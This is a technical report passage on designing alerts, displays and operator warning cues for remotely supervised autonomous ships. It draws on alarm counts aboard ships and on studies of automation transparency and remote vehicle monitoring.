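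Setting four thresholds, one for each class of alert, also has little value if operators don't distinguish between the classes. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports that none of the officers interviewed on 15 ships distinguished warnings from alarms, even when the interviewers explained the terms. IMO's own definitions of a warning conflict. Its bridge standard says a warning requires immediate attention, while its 2009 *Code on Alerts and Indicators* says a warning requires no immediate attention or action.

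### How often alarms sound on ships in service

Schliemann-Haug's recent study for Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships against technical rules, counted alarms on two conventional passenger ships. The sister ships were both less than three years old and complied with the bridge alert standard. Observers on the bridges recorded every alarm by hand. On similar overnight voyages of nearly 16 hours in calm weather, they counted 352 alarms on one ship and 105 on the other.

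| Bridge alarms per hour | Three passenger ships, 2004 | First sister ship, company settings | Second sister ship, looser settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 3.2 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Coastal waters | 10.8 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Confined waters | 26.2 | 41.6 | 14.2 |

Schliemann-Haug reports about 197% more alarms in open sea than in 2004, an average based on only one voyage by each of two ships. The second ship had about a third more alarms than the 2004 average in open sea, about the same number near the coast, and just over half as many in confined waters. The 2004 investigation also did not report its routes or how long its observations lasted.

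The more useful comparison is between the two sister ships. The first used the radar and chart settings in company policy, and the second used looser ones that its captain had ordered. The second ship sounded fewer than a third as many alarms. The voyages also differed in other ways, since the first ship left through a long harbour entrance and the observers saw slightly less traffic on the second voyage. The comparison shows how much a threshold might change the number of alarms, but not whether the captain's choice was a good one, because no one counted the dangers that each ship's system missed.

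A third count, on the first ship during a night passage of the Strait of Gibraltar, reached 163 alarms in two hours and 41 minutes. The officers guessed there had been 50 to 70. They were navigating mainly by looking out of the window while a lookout muted the alarms. Schliemann-Haug considers this sensible. It may well have been sensible with a clear view and two officers and two lookouts on the bridge, but a remote operator can't navigate by looking out of the window.

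These counts cover every kind of alarm, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for collision alerts. Of the 352 alarms on the first voyage, 60 came from the radar and 66 from the electronic chart. Another 50 came from one or the other, 59 came from the propulsion controls, and the observers couldn't identify 74. Many of the chart alerts accurately reported that the ship was nearing a waypoint or crossing a marked area, but an officer following the route already knew this.

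If a centre forwarded every alarm from three such ships to one operator, the operator would receive an average of 67 alarms an hour at the first ship's rate, or 20 at the second's. An international standard for the process industries sets the upper limit of what is probably acceptable at 12 an hour per operator. Schliemann-Haug suspects that even 12 is too many for people who also have to manoeuvre a ship.

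### Removing alarms without raising the threshold

An operator on shore may also be responsible for machinery alarms, which are even more numerous. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) draws on 40 million events from 11 ships. One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineers estimated 22. During one departure, a watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* gives results from the company's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (January 2026). Fewer than half of the ships stayed below 30 alarms an hour, and the highest peak was 4,691 in ten minutes.

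On average, the ten most frequent alarms accounted for nearly 39% of the total. On one cruise ship, engineers who worked through the top ten with the crew cut alarms by 21% in the first week, and later found a further 27% reduction. Lloyd's Register attributes many such alarms to poor commissioning, badly tuned processes or faulty instruments. Repairing an instrument that reads low when the tank is full removes false alarms without hiding real ones, so a centre should make such repairs before it raises any threshold.

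Silencing alarms that keep clearing themselves is riskier. Porathe recounts how the diesel generators on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* registered 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine one morning in March 2019. Each cleared within seconds. That afternoon the generators shut down in a storm off the Norwegian coast, and the ship came within about a ship's length of running aground with 1,373 people on board. Porathe wrote before the investigation had finished, but he thinks the probable cause was too little oil, which sloshed about in the heavy seas. A filter that dropped alarms lasting a few seconds would have removed all 18. A better rule might have combined them into one persistent alert, since 18 brief alarms from several generators are stronger evidence of a problem than any one of them.

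### Choosing a setting

An operating company can measure false alarms much faster than misses. Suppose a centre watches three ships, each with an encounter every two hours, and five encounters in 1,000 are unsafe. After four weeks of continuous operation, it will have seen about 1,000 encounters and, at the sensitive setting, some 50 false alarms. Only about five of the encounters will have been unsafe, far too few to estimate a hit rate. Even the 59 unsafe encounters needed to support a 5% limit on misses would take nearly 11 months to collect, and someone would have to identify those that raised no alert. A company that adjusts its alert limits in response to complaints will therefore have good evidence of any fall in false alarms but almost none of any rise in misses.

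Engineers can use recorded traffic to compare thresholds. If the centre stores every encounter, including those that triggered no alert, experts can judge which were unsafe, and engineers can replay the records to calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each candidate threshold. Simulated failures can add to the unsafe encounters, provided that engineers weight them to match the base rate at sea before calculating what share of alerts will be real.

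The replay can't show how operators will respond to alerts. To find out, the centre should run long simulator watches at two or three of the candidate settings. In each watch, the share of alerts that are real should match what that setting would produce in service. The centre should record how many real alerts operators act on, how quickly they act, and how many dangers they find without an alert.

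## Deciding what an alert says, when it comes and what silence means

Two alerts with the same threshold can still lead an operator to act differently. One might come six minutes before the ferry meets the coaster and show the ferry's planned turn, while the other might come two minutes later and give only the closest point of approach. A designer has to choose when an alert comes, how urgent it looks, what reason it gives, how much of the ship's plan it shows, and what the operator sees when there is no alert. Nobody appears to have tested all of these choices together on ships. The most direct evidence about alerts and needless intervention comes from road vehicles, and much of the maritime work consists of proposals not yet tried on operators.

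### When the alert comes

An alert should leave a slow operator enough time to act:

latest time for the alert = last moment to act − time a slow operator needs

The operator of the faulty ferry has about three and a half minutes to intervene, so one who needs three minutes has to get the alert within the first 30 seconds. An alert sent when the ferry fails to turn, after two minutes, helps only operators who need 90 seconds or less.

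How long operators need to respond to an alert depends on what they were doing. Porathe, a design researcher in Trondheim, thinks seconds could be enough for someone who has been following the encounter, while someone busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes. He proposes "operator readiness levels", each with a maximum response time. A centre would schedule operators at different levels over a shift, and the ship's software would adapt to the expected response time. The ship could then alert a busy operator earlier than one who was already watching it. But an operator may be less ready than scheduled, for example after just leaving the desk, so the centre would also need a rule for passing an unanswered alert to a colleague.

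In an earlier concept paper, *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe suggests giving operators decisions that are one to ten minutes away and leaving split-second ones entirely to the software. That division is sensible, but it doesn't justify suppressing a late alert if the software has no safe action of its own. In the canal experiment, a warning that left only 20 seconds still prevented most of the late takeovers.

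Earlier alerts should reduce under-intervention, but they could also lead to more needless takeovers, because the operator spends longer watching a ship that doesn't seem to be reacting.

### Grades of urgency

Colour is a weak way to show urgency because its meaning varies between systems. In Porathe's sketch of an alarm screen, an orange border marks a warning that requires no manual action. In the road-vehicle experiment described below, an amber border meant that a vehicle had stopped, probably temporarily. The interviews on 15 ships also found that officers often don't distinguish warnings from alarms.

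A required action with a deadline is harder to misread. The message could be "No action needed" for the working ferry, "Check this ship within two minutes" for a doubtful encounter, and "Decide within three minutes" for the faulty ferry. The lowest grade, "No action needed", should reduce over-intervention by giving the operator a reason to leave the ship alone. But it could cause under-intervention if the software gave a dangerous encounter that grade. This is a real possibility, because software that misjudges an encounter will probably misjudge its urgency too.

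A centre with several ships also has to decide which alert to list first. Asplund and Ulfvengren, in their work for the BOAUT project, suggest directing operators' attention according to how near each threat is. The time left to act would be a better measure of nearness than distance alone. Ranked by distance, a tug following half a mile behind the ferry at the same speed would come above the coaster, although the tug isn't getting any closer. Ranking by time would put the coaster first, and would also allow for ships that respond slowly.

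### Taking away an expected signal

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University tested a graded signal by occasionally leaving it out. Their 24 participants monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles in four 15-minute trials. Each vehicle appeared as a video of a drive around Coventry, with stops averaging about 20 seconds. Participants had to identify vehicles that needed help and assign them to an imaginary remote driver.

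The researchers designed some stops, averaging 51 seconds, to prompt an intervention. The vehicle might request assistance, stay put after a traffic light turned green, or stop without giving a reason. The other stops were distractors that needed no intervention, such as waiting at a red light or letting a passenger out.

Each vehicle's section of the screen had the video, a text message with the reason for the stop, a stopwatch showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a coloured border. According to the instructions, green meant the vehicle was not stopped, amber meant it had probably stopped only temporarily, and red meant it might have stopped for good. The border turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds.

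In each trial, one vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds in its final event, but the border didn't change. Two of each participant's four final events called for an intervention and two, the distractors, did not. Participants intervened more often in both kinds of event without the amber signal, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the needed interventions. Wilcoxon signed-rank tests comparing each person's intervention rates with and without the signal gave Z = −2.858 (p = 0.004) for stops that called for an intervention and Z = −3.166 (p = 0.002) for distractors.

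The amber signal therefore reduced both needless and needed interventions. We would expect this if amber made people more willing to wait, whether or not waiting was right. A centre that counted only needless interventions would have considered the signal a success.

Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (correlation 0.83). More than half of all needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Participants said they couldn't tell how these stops were progressing, and one said they began to doubt that a long stop was deliberate.

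Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a preference for action over waiting and to the mental tension of an unfinished event, but they didn't measure either. A simpler explanation is that waiting time was useful evidence. Stops that required help lasted much longer than the average stop, so it was sensible for someone watching the stopwatch to become more suspicious after 45 seconds.

The vehicles' messages had the strongest effect. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a message requested it and held back 94% of the time when there was no request. Some vehicles that needed help sent no request, so these figures are not sensitivity and specificity.

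The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to alert design. Participants had learned to expect amber after ten seconds, so its absence may itself have looked like a fault. People who had never had an amber signal might have behaved differently. If the border stayed green, the screen also showed conflicting information, with a colour that meant "not stopped" next to a running stopwatch. The signal was missing only in final events, so tiredness or growing impatience could have contributed to the result. Keeping the signal in the final event for half of the participants would have helped check this. Each person had only two final events of each kind, so their intervention rate without the signal could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

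The instructions described amber as a sign of a temporary stop, so people who waited were doing as they had been told. An amber border that meant "check this vehicle" might have had the opposite effect.

Ships also differ from stopped cars, because a car waiting at a junction usually becomes no more dangerous, while a ferry at 12 knots covers 370 metres a minute. A needless intervention in the experiment was only a call to an imaginary driver, so it couldn't make the traffic worse. The result still suggests that a countdown is worth testing at sea. During the two minutes before the working ferry turns, it would give the operator a reason to wait and a definite time to stop waiting.

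### The reason for the alert

The Storfjorden participants tended to override plans they couldn't explain, so a short explanation should prevent some needless takeovers. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested two kinds of explanation with psychology students in a simplified ship-collision task. A decision aid recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn, and the students could follow or reject its advice.

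In the first experiment, the aid gave the right direction in 28 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn. The researchers told 72 students beforehand that it weighed passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. When the aid correctly advised a left turn, which broke the rules the students had been taught, they followed the advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment with an aid that did not take the rules into account. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85% in the earlier experiment.

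People accepted more good advice and less bad advice, which is what a designer wants. But the results come from two separate experiments, and the aid's calculations changed along with its explanation, so we can't tell which change made the difference. It is still reasonable to give a specific reason when a ship's plan differs from what an operator would expect under the rules. "Turns to port: shoal to starboard" takes a few seconds to read and gives the operator something to check against the chart.

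In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. These students followed 75.3% of the advice on turns, while the others followed 72.2%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 60.6% and 51.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second would be harmful if real.

The scores may have been hard to use, because advice scored between 65% and 69% was right about 59% of the time and advice scored between 75% and 80% was always right. Scores that covered a wider range and matched the advice's accuracy more closely might have helped. Until someone shows that they do, designers have little reason to add a figure like the certainty index of 98 that Porathe's sketch gives for a planned turn.

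Giving operators a reason can also make them less likely to intervene when they should, because it can make a bad plan sound sensible. The faulty ferry's software could truthfully report that none of the ships in its plan required action, which would give the operator a clear but dangerously incomplete explanation.

### The ship's intended manoeuvre

Showing the planned manoeuvre can help prevent both unnecessary and missed interventions, because the operator can tell before the turn is due whether the ferry is working or faulty.

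In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues divided the information on such displays into three layers to prepare for an experiment. The decision layer shows the planned track, whether the ship will give way, and its current and next actions. The analysis layer adds the ships that matter most, the type of encounter with each, and the room available for manoeuvring. The input layer adds every detected ship and the state of the sensors. The researchers start with the decision because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the ship can avoid a collision. They warn that showing everything at once would probably be too much to take in.

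On the faulty ferry, the decision layer shows the track running straight ahead with no give-way label, which should surprise anyone who knows Rule 15. The analysis layer doesn't mark the coaster as a relevant ship. The input layer shows whether the sensors detected the coaster, and so whether the fault lies in detection or planning. In every layer, however, the operator has to notice that something is missing, which is harder than noticing a red symbol. A separate program should therefore compare the radar picture with the plan and sound an alert if the plan omits a nearby ship.

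The experiment, with 34 navigators, is part of the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The amount of information about the system's reasoning affected the navigators' awareness of the situation and their performance, but not their mental workload. The thesis concludes that operators need insight into the system's reasoning to supervise ships safely. The result is encouraging because the participants were navigators and the task was collision avoidance. But the 70 traffic situations that van de Merwe and colleagues developed as groundwork left out bad weather and technical failures, and the ship was in direct conflict with at most one other vessel at a time. Good results in these situations don't show that operators would catch a plan based on data with a ship missing.

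Porathe proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display" for an operator who turns to a ship after working on something else. A window opens with the alarm and shows an overview of the traffic, the software's assessment of the problem, its intended solution and a simple way to change it. The window also states what the software will do if the operator doesn't respond, and a timer counts down to that action. In one sketch, a solid green line marks the chosen route, dashed green lines mark others that comply with the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines mark those that don't. The operator can select another route with a click, or take manual control as a last resort.

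In his later paper, Porathe adds the weather and an icon that shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge. He insists that software should never hand control of the ship to an unprepared operator. A late response would then do less harm, because the ship would carry out its stated action while the operator was still reading. Operators could also make small changes by choosing between routes, without taking full control.

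But if the ship acts unless someone objects before the countdown ends, an operator can approve a bad plan by doing nothing. Some of the Storfjorden researchers already found a tendency towards passive decisions with the richer displays they tested in 2025. Porathe also recognises that the window won't open if the software misses the problem, and will waste the operator's time with irrelevant information if the software misdiagnoses it.

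Neither of Porathe's papers includes user tests. Christensen and colleagues came closer by having operators think aloud between an alert and an override, while a screen showed the ship's fallback manoeuvre and a map. Their study was small and meant to find out what operators need, so it can't show whether the display reduces over- or under-intervention.

### What the display shows when nothing is wrong

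An operator may get no alert because the ship has checked the traffic and found no danger, because it has missed a danger, or because the alerting software or the data link has failed. The operator may assume that the first reason is the right one.

The difference matters even if failures are rare. In the invented example with 5 unsafe encounters in 1,000, an encounter without an alert has about a 0.03% chance of being unsafe at the sensitive setting and 0.1% at the less sensitive one. If the alerting software has crashed, there are no alerts, and the chance is 0.5%. Under the earlier assumptions, an encounter is worth looking at if its chance of being unsafe is above about 0.2%. The operator can therefore skip encounters without alerts while the software works, but has to know when it has failed in order to start looking at every one.

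Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when a vehicle is performing as expected, and no message when it is uncertain. Confirming messages are a good idea for ships, but using silence to signal uncertainty is risky, because the operator can't distinguish an uncertain ship from one whose data link has failed, and may not notice a missing message while busy with another ship. Uncertainty should have its own message, such as "Cannot identify the object ahead". Silence also wouldn't help with the faulty ferry, because its software detects no uncertainty and would keep sending the confirming message.

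A status display should therefore show things the operator can check. For the working ferry, one line could read "Turns 40° to starboard in 1:20, passes 0.46 miles behind coaster". Another could give the age of the latest radar picture, the number of nearby ships on the radar and the number in the plan. For the faulty ferry, the second line might read "Radar 4 ships, plan 3 ships". The two counts have to come from separate sources, or they will always match.

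Porathe shows a similar idea for a small passenger ferry in Trondheim. A panel lists the steps of the crossing and the estimated time for each, such as 39 seconds until docking begins. The progress updates that Bogg and Birrell's participants wanted would serve the same purpose. Such updates should reduce needless takeovers during a wait, but a display that has been right for months can also make operators look at the traffic less often. A permanent green light would probably be worse than a countdown, because it looks the same whether or not the ship does what it planned.

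Porathe also suggests keeping a copy of the ship's decision software on shore, with the same information as the original. If the data link failed briefly, the copy could continue to show the operator what the ship was probably doing, which might prevent a hasty reaction to a blank screen. But the copy would have no data on a boat that appeared after the link failed, so the operator could infer little about the real traffic from a lack of alerts during that time. The simulated picture should look clearly different from the live one and show the age of the last real data.

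### Explanation, overload and misplaced trust

An operator who reads 200 words a minute takes 30 seconds to read a 100-word explanation. For each minute that the ferry's turn is late, it passes about 0.1 miles closer to the coaster, so a 30-second delay brings it about 0.05 miles closer. That is acceptable for one explanation, but not if the operator also has to read about two other ships.

Showing operators more information affects their workload differently across experiments. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 articles from many fields, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) describe one study in which people looked longer at displays with more information, and another in which workload rose, apparently because people had more text to read. In other studies, workload stayed the same or fell. The amount of information is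 therefore a poor predictor of workload. A line showing the planned track may save the operator a calculation, while a paragraph about the same track adds to the work.

Benefits also depend on what the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. In two, people performed better when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. The third, in which automation took over whole procedures, did not find this benefit. An autonomous ship that plans and carries out its own manoeuvres is more like the third case, which is a reason to be cautious about the good results with navigators.

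Seafarers also worry about misplaced trust. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or watch officers. Respondents looked at still images of two encounters, first without help and then with an assistant's recommendation and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. They generally found the output easy to understand, but mostly disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. In written answers, they worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves and that faulty sensor data would produce wrong advice.

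The survey can't show whether an explanation would protect against either problem. The assistant was never wrong, and respondents' own assessments generally matched the expected ones, so most had no reason to change their minds. A useful follow-up would give some respondents a well-explained but bad recommendation and count how many accept it.

Another way to limit overload is to adapt the display to the operator's state. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, finds that unsafe operator actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when there is least time to read. It proposes estimating the operator's workload and adjusting what the system explains and when. This could help, but it also makes silence harder to interpret. If the sensor status disappears from the screen, the operator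 might assume the sensors are fine when the software has only hidden the status to give them less to read. A safer version would adjust the length of explanations but always show the planned action, the deadline and any known fault in the same place.

On present evidence, an alert should put the decision and a one-line reason first, and let the operator open further details. A centre should test the display with both good and bad plans before adding more to it.

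### One ferry alert, written twice

Suppose a separate monitoring program finds that the coaster is on the ferry's radar but missing from its plan. A poor alert might read:

> WARNING 0417: COLLISION RISK. CPA 0.05 NM. TCPA 6.0 MIN. CHECK AUTONOMY STATUS.

A better one would be:

> **Decide within 3:00. The ferry has no plan to avoid a coaster to starboard.**
>
> Radar shows the coaster, but the ferry's plan leaves it out. The ferry must give way.
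>
> If you do nothing: the ferry slows to 6 knots in 3:00 and passes 0.3 miles behind.
>
> Slow to 6 knots now (passes 0.55 miles behind)
>
> Turn 40° to starboard now (passes 0.66 miles behind)
>
> Take control

The alert reads "Decide within 3:00" instead of "Warning" so that the operator knows what to do and by when. It shows this deadline instead of the time to closest point of approach (TCPA), which is six minutes here, because an operator who treated the TCPA as the time available would act too late.

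The first line also names the problem, which the CPA can't show because its value is the same for the working ferry. The alert no longer includes its code, which only an engineer needs and which can stay in the log.

The better alert gives the result of the check and identifies both sources, so the operator can compare the radar picture with the plan. It also states that the ferry must give way, because holding course would be correct if the ferry were the stand-on vessel. With "Check autonomy status", the operator would have to look for the fault on another screen.

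The poor alert leaves the operator to guess what the ferry will do if they don't respond. The better one states a default action, slowing down, which protects against a slow response and gives the operator less reason to rush to take the controls. The slowdown has to run on board, work without the data link and be independent of the planning software, which has already failed to account for the coaster. Slowing down would not suit an encounter in which the ferry was the stand-on vessel.

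The first two buttons let the operator act without steering by hand. Each shows the passing distance it would produce if the ferry responded at once and the coaster kept its course and speed. "Take control" comes last because it requires the most from someone who has only just turned to this ship. It still takes only one press, in case the operator sees something on the camera that makes both other choices wrong.

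## Letting the operator warn the ship without taking control

Suppose an autonomous ferry is about to pass a group of kayaks, and its software predicts that they will all keep going. The operator on shore sees that one paddler has stopped and is looking back, and suspects that the kayak will turn into the ferry's path. A participant in the Swedish BOAUT trials thought of a similar danger. The operator's suspicion is useful, but if the ship accepts only a takeover, the operator has no way to pass it on.

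A risk cue would let the operator tell the autonomy system about a danger while the system keeps control and decides what to do. The BOAUT researchers concluded that operators, especially those in vessel traffic services (VTS), must be able to pass such cues to the ship's reasoning. The University of York's project page lists this among the topics that need more attention and describes the alternative as having to resort to full control.

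VTS operators need cues most because their job is already to inform and advise while the crew steers. An officer who hears by radio that a kayak is turning back can act on it. Without a crew, the same warning has to be in a form that software can use. Asplund and Ulfvengren point out that nobody has yet settled who will be allowed to take over an autonomous ship in an emergency. It could be staff of a private shipping company or a public VTS provider.

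A cue such as "This kayak may turn back" suits an operator who has noticed something but has not worked out what the ship should do about it. It leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the software, which can account for the ferry's stopping distance and the position of everything else on the radar. An order such as "Slow to 6 knots" is a form of tactical control, because the operator has already chosen the manoeuvre.

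### Where a cue can enter the software

One common kind of collision-avoidance software simulates a limited set of courses and speeds at each step. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, it scores each option for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and manoeuvring effort, then picks the best. A cue could change this calculation in several places.

The simplest cue is a temporary speed limit, which removes every option above, say, 6 knots. The operator can set one without identifying an object, even if the sensors haven't detected anything. Travelling half a mile at 6 knots instead of 12 adds two and a half minutes to the ferry's trip. Like any order to slow down, it would be wrong if the ferry were the stand-on vessel.

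A temporary no-go area removes every option whose track enters it. This works well for divers, who stay near their flag and whom the ship's sensors can't see, but badly for kayaks. A kayak moving at 3 knots can leave a 100-metre-radius circle centred on it in 65 seconds.

The operator could instead ask for a wider safety distance around one kayak, and the protected area would move with the kayak. A kayak that turns back needs 130 seconds to reach the ferry's path if the ferry passes at 200 metres, compared with 65 seconds at 100 metres. This works only while the software is tracking the kayak.

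The fourth option is to raise the probability that the kayak will turn back. The software then simulates one future in which the kayak carries on and one in which it turns back, and weights each by its probability. This option gives the software the most freedom to find a good response, such as slowing a little and passing slightly wider. It also requires the most capable software, because a program that assumes every other vessel will hold its course and speed cannot use the information.

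Designers have to decide how many kinds of cue to offer. Asplund and Ulfvengren cite the law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory that nobody can control a system effectively with a tool that has less variety than the system. If the only cue is "slow down", an operator can't tell the ship that the danger is to port. With a menu of forty cues, the operator could express almost anything, but might not find the right cue before a kayak turned. A designer could start with two cues, "this object may move unexpectedly" and "keep out of this area", and add others when operators' takeovers show that something is missing.

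### What researchers have built so far

Nobody appears to have tested this kind of risk cue with people supervising ships, but several projects have developed some of what it would need.

A ship needs a running estimate of risk before it can use a cue about risk. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, by Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, outlines how to build one. In supervisory risk control, the ship's own control system assesses and controls risk during the voyage, a job that otherwise falls to the operator and the organisation on shore. Analysts first list the hazardous events, the control actions that could lead to them, and the causes of those actions. They then turn the causes into a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Cheng and colleagues used for late takeovers. As conditions change at sea, the network updates the likelihood of each hazardous event and can give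 an early warning.

Utne and colleagues require the system to be able to observe the causes in the risk model during operation. An operator could help by reporting what sensors can't detect, such as that a paddler has lost their nerve. The operator's cue could set the state of one item in the network, and the software would recalculate the rest. The framework is a method for constructing the risk model, illustrated with a case study, and Utne and colleagues call it a first step. It provides no evidence about how operators would use such a model.

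Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance*, came closer to a working tool. They object to designs that simply switch between automatic and manual control, because an operator who takes over has to analyse the encounter from scratch and find a safe manoeuvre alone. In their system, the operator and the software share the same view of the encounter. The display shows every possible change of heading along one axis and every possible change of speed along the other. A red region marks the combinations that would lead to a collision, and an asterisk marks the combination the software has chosen.

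If the operator does nothing, the ship carries out the software's choice. An operator who disagrees can pick any point outside the red region, and the ship follows that choice instead. Picking a point inside the red region sets off an alarm. In one simulated crossing, two ships were each making 10 knots and the operator's ship had to give way. The software, which ignores the COLREGs by design, proposed a turn to port, which the rules discourage. When a starboard turn was entered instead, the ship passed safely and the software did not then revert to port.

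This addresses one cause of over-intervention well, because an operator can correct a manoeuvre without having to steer. It is still tactical control, because the operator chooses the manoeuvre. It also can't help much with the kayak, because the red region shows only the collisions the software predicts, so the water in front of a kayak about to turn would look safe. Huang and colleagues ran computer simulations without human participants, so their results don't show whether people would read the display correctly in a hurry. They also note that someone would have to monitor the system all the time.

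One option they list is closer to a cue. With some software, a dissatisfied operator can change the formula that ranks manoeuvres and let the software choose again. *An Optimized Collision Avoidance Decision-Making System for Autonomous Ships* takes a related approach, using "risk appetite", the amount of risk one is willing to accept, to guide the choice of manoeuvre within the COLREGs. But such a setting applies to the whole encounter, and an operator worried about one kayak would want to point out that kayak to the software.

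The thesis *Sailing with a Ghost Ship* offers design guidelines for a tactical control screen, on which an operator gives a course plan to a semi-autonomous cargo ship that Rolls-Royce Marine was developing. These guidelines help with the screen's layout, but a course plan, too, specifies only where the ship should go, not what it should watch out for.

### How much one flag should count

In an invented example, the ferry's software estimates a 2% chance that a kayak will turn back. Operators can flag a kayak that worries them. They flag 70% of the kayaks that later turn back and 5% of those that don't, so their flags have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, using the same terms as for takeovers.

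Out of 1,000 kayaks, 20 turn and the operators flag 14 of them. They also flag 49 of the 980 that carry on. A flagged kayak therefore turns in 14 cases out of 63:

(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.22

So a flag raises the chance from 2% to 22%. If the operators flagged 30% of the harmless kayaks, there would be 294 needless flags instead of 49, and the chance would rise only to 4.5%.

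At each probability p, the ferry should take the option to which the software gives the lowest average score. Suppose holding 12 knots scores 0 if the kayak carries on and 100 if it turns. Slowing to 6 knots scores 9 for the delay, plus 10 if the kayak turns, because some danger remains. Stopping scores 14 either way.

| Chance that the kayak turns | Hold 12 knots (100p) | Slow to 6 knots (9 + 10p) | Stop (14) | Ferry's choice |
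|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no cue) | 2 | 9.2 | 14 | Hold speed |
| 4.5% (flag from operators who flag 30% of harmless kayaks) | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14 | Hold speed |
| 22% (flag from operators who flag 5% of harmless kayaks) | 22 | 11.2 | 14 | Slow |
| 80% (two independent flags) | 80 | 17 | 14 | Stop |

With these scores, the ferry slows when the chance that the kayak will turn exceeds 10% and stops when it exceeds 50%. Slowing removes most of the danger, so stopping is worthwhile only if the kayak will probably turn. These thresholds depend heavily on the scores. If holding speed scored 300 when the kayak turned, the ferry would slow at any chance above 3.1%, so even a flag from the less selective operators would make it slow.

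The calculation also assumes that the flag adds new information. The software might have estimated 2% because it had already detected the kayak slowing down. If the operator flagged the kayak for the same reason, the ferry would count the same evidence twice. Similarly, the two flags in the last row justify a figure of 80% only if two people judged the kayak independently. A VTS operator who flags it after hearing the remote operator's concern over the radio adds very little information.

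Nobody has published figures on how well operators foresee what a kayak will do, so a company would have to measure this itself. It could show operators recordings of small craft near ferries, pause each one before it showed whether the craft turned or carried on, and ask whether they would flag the craft. If operators flagged harmless kayaks nearly as often as dangerous ones, the cue wouldn't be worth building.

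### Rules for using a cue

An operator who is sure that an object ahead is a floating branch and not a swimmer could save the ferry a needless stop by saying so. But wrongly telling the ship that an object is harmless is more dangerous than a needless warning, because it removes a protection the ship already had. A sensible rule would let operators make the ship more cautious at any time, but less cautious only when the software has prompted them to identify an object, the ship is stopped or moving slowly, and the sensors show nothing that contradicts their answer.

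The software shouldn't treat a missing flag as a sign of safety either. In the example, a kayak that an operator has studied and not flagged has only a 0.6% chance of turning. But if the operator was looking at another ship, the chance is still 2%, and the software usually can't detect whether the operator studied the kayak.

A cue to be more cautious can create a new hazard, such as when a wide berth around a kayak takes the ferry towards a shoal, so the software has to check the new plan against everything else. Several cues together might also leave it with no permitted manoeuvre, in which case the ferry should slow down, if that is safe, and ask the operator which cue to relax. Huang and colleagues describe a similar problem in their automatic mode, which simplifies the region of safe manoeuvres and so can miss one that a person would see easily.

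A cue about a kayak should end when the ferry has passed it. If the operator forgets to cancel a speed limit and the ferry sails its last three miles at 6 knots, it arrives 15 minutes late. A cue that ends too soon is worse, because the operator may think the ferry is still taking the kayak into account. The display should therefore show the time left and offer the option to extend the cue. A no-go area around divers should stay in force until someone confirms that the divers are out of the water, rather than expire after a fixed time.

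When the operator sends a warning, the ship could confirm it by showing what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, which is how van de Merwe and colleagues describe transparency. For example: "Slowing to 6 knots. Kayak flagged to starboard may turn back. Returns to 12 knots in 2:30." The ship should also mark the kayak in the camera picture, so that the operator can see whether the software has attached the warning to the right object. The five operators in Christensen and colleagues' harbour runs asked for much of this. They disliked dividing their attention between map and camera, and they wanted the hazard labelled in the camera view, short texts, and an indication of when the system had last seen the object.

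Without confirmation that a cue arrived, an operator can't tell whether the software rated it too weak or never received it. Lost cues deserve more study. Neurohr and colleagues cite two literature reviews that found that very few hazard analyses of autonomous ships consider communication between ship and centre.

The remote operator is the obvious person to send the ship a warning. Vessel traffic service (VTS) operators may know more about local traffic, but they are responsible for a whole area. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* recounts how the vessel *Maria M* ran aground while a VTS operator had information that might have helped. The investigation found several causes on the bridge, including poor knowledge of the equipment. It also concluded that the VTS operator should have reacted, although the vessel was outside the VTS area and its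 transponder data were missing. Experience may help VTS operators recognise when a ship is behaving oddly, but they have a vast amount of information to look through, and they can't send a warning about a danger they haven't noticed.

The 2024 draft of the MASS Code, which Christensen and colleagues quote, required the operator's approval for any change to the voyage plan. A company could therefore let a VTS cue slow the ship briefly without waiting for the remote operator, but require the operator's approval for anything that alters the route. Sending every VTS cue through the operator would add a delay and interrupt someone who may be busy with another ship, although it would be simpler.

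Cues might also come from the public, such as a kayaker's friend on the beach with a phone. The BOAUT researchers list how to use information from untrusted sources reliably as an open question. In the kayak example, members of the public may flag so many harmless kayaks that each flag is worth little, and some might send false flags to stop a ferry for fun, so their reports should go to an operator first.

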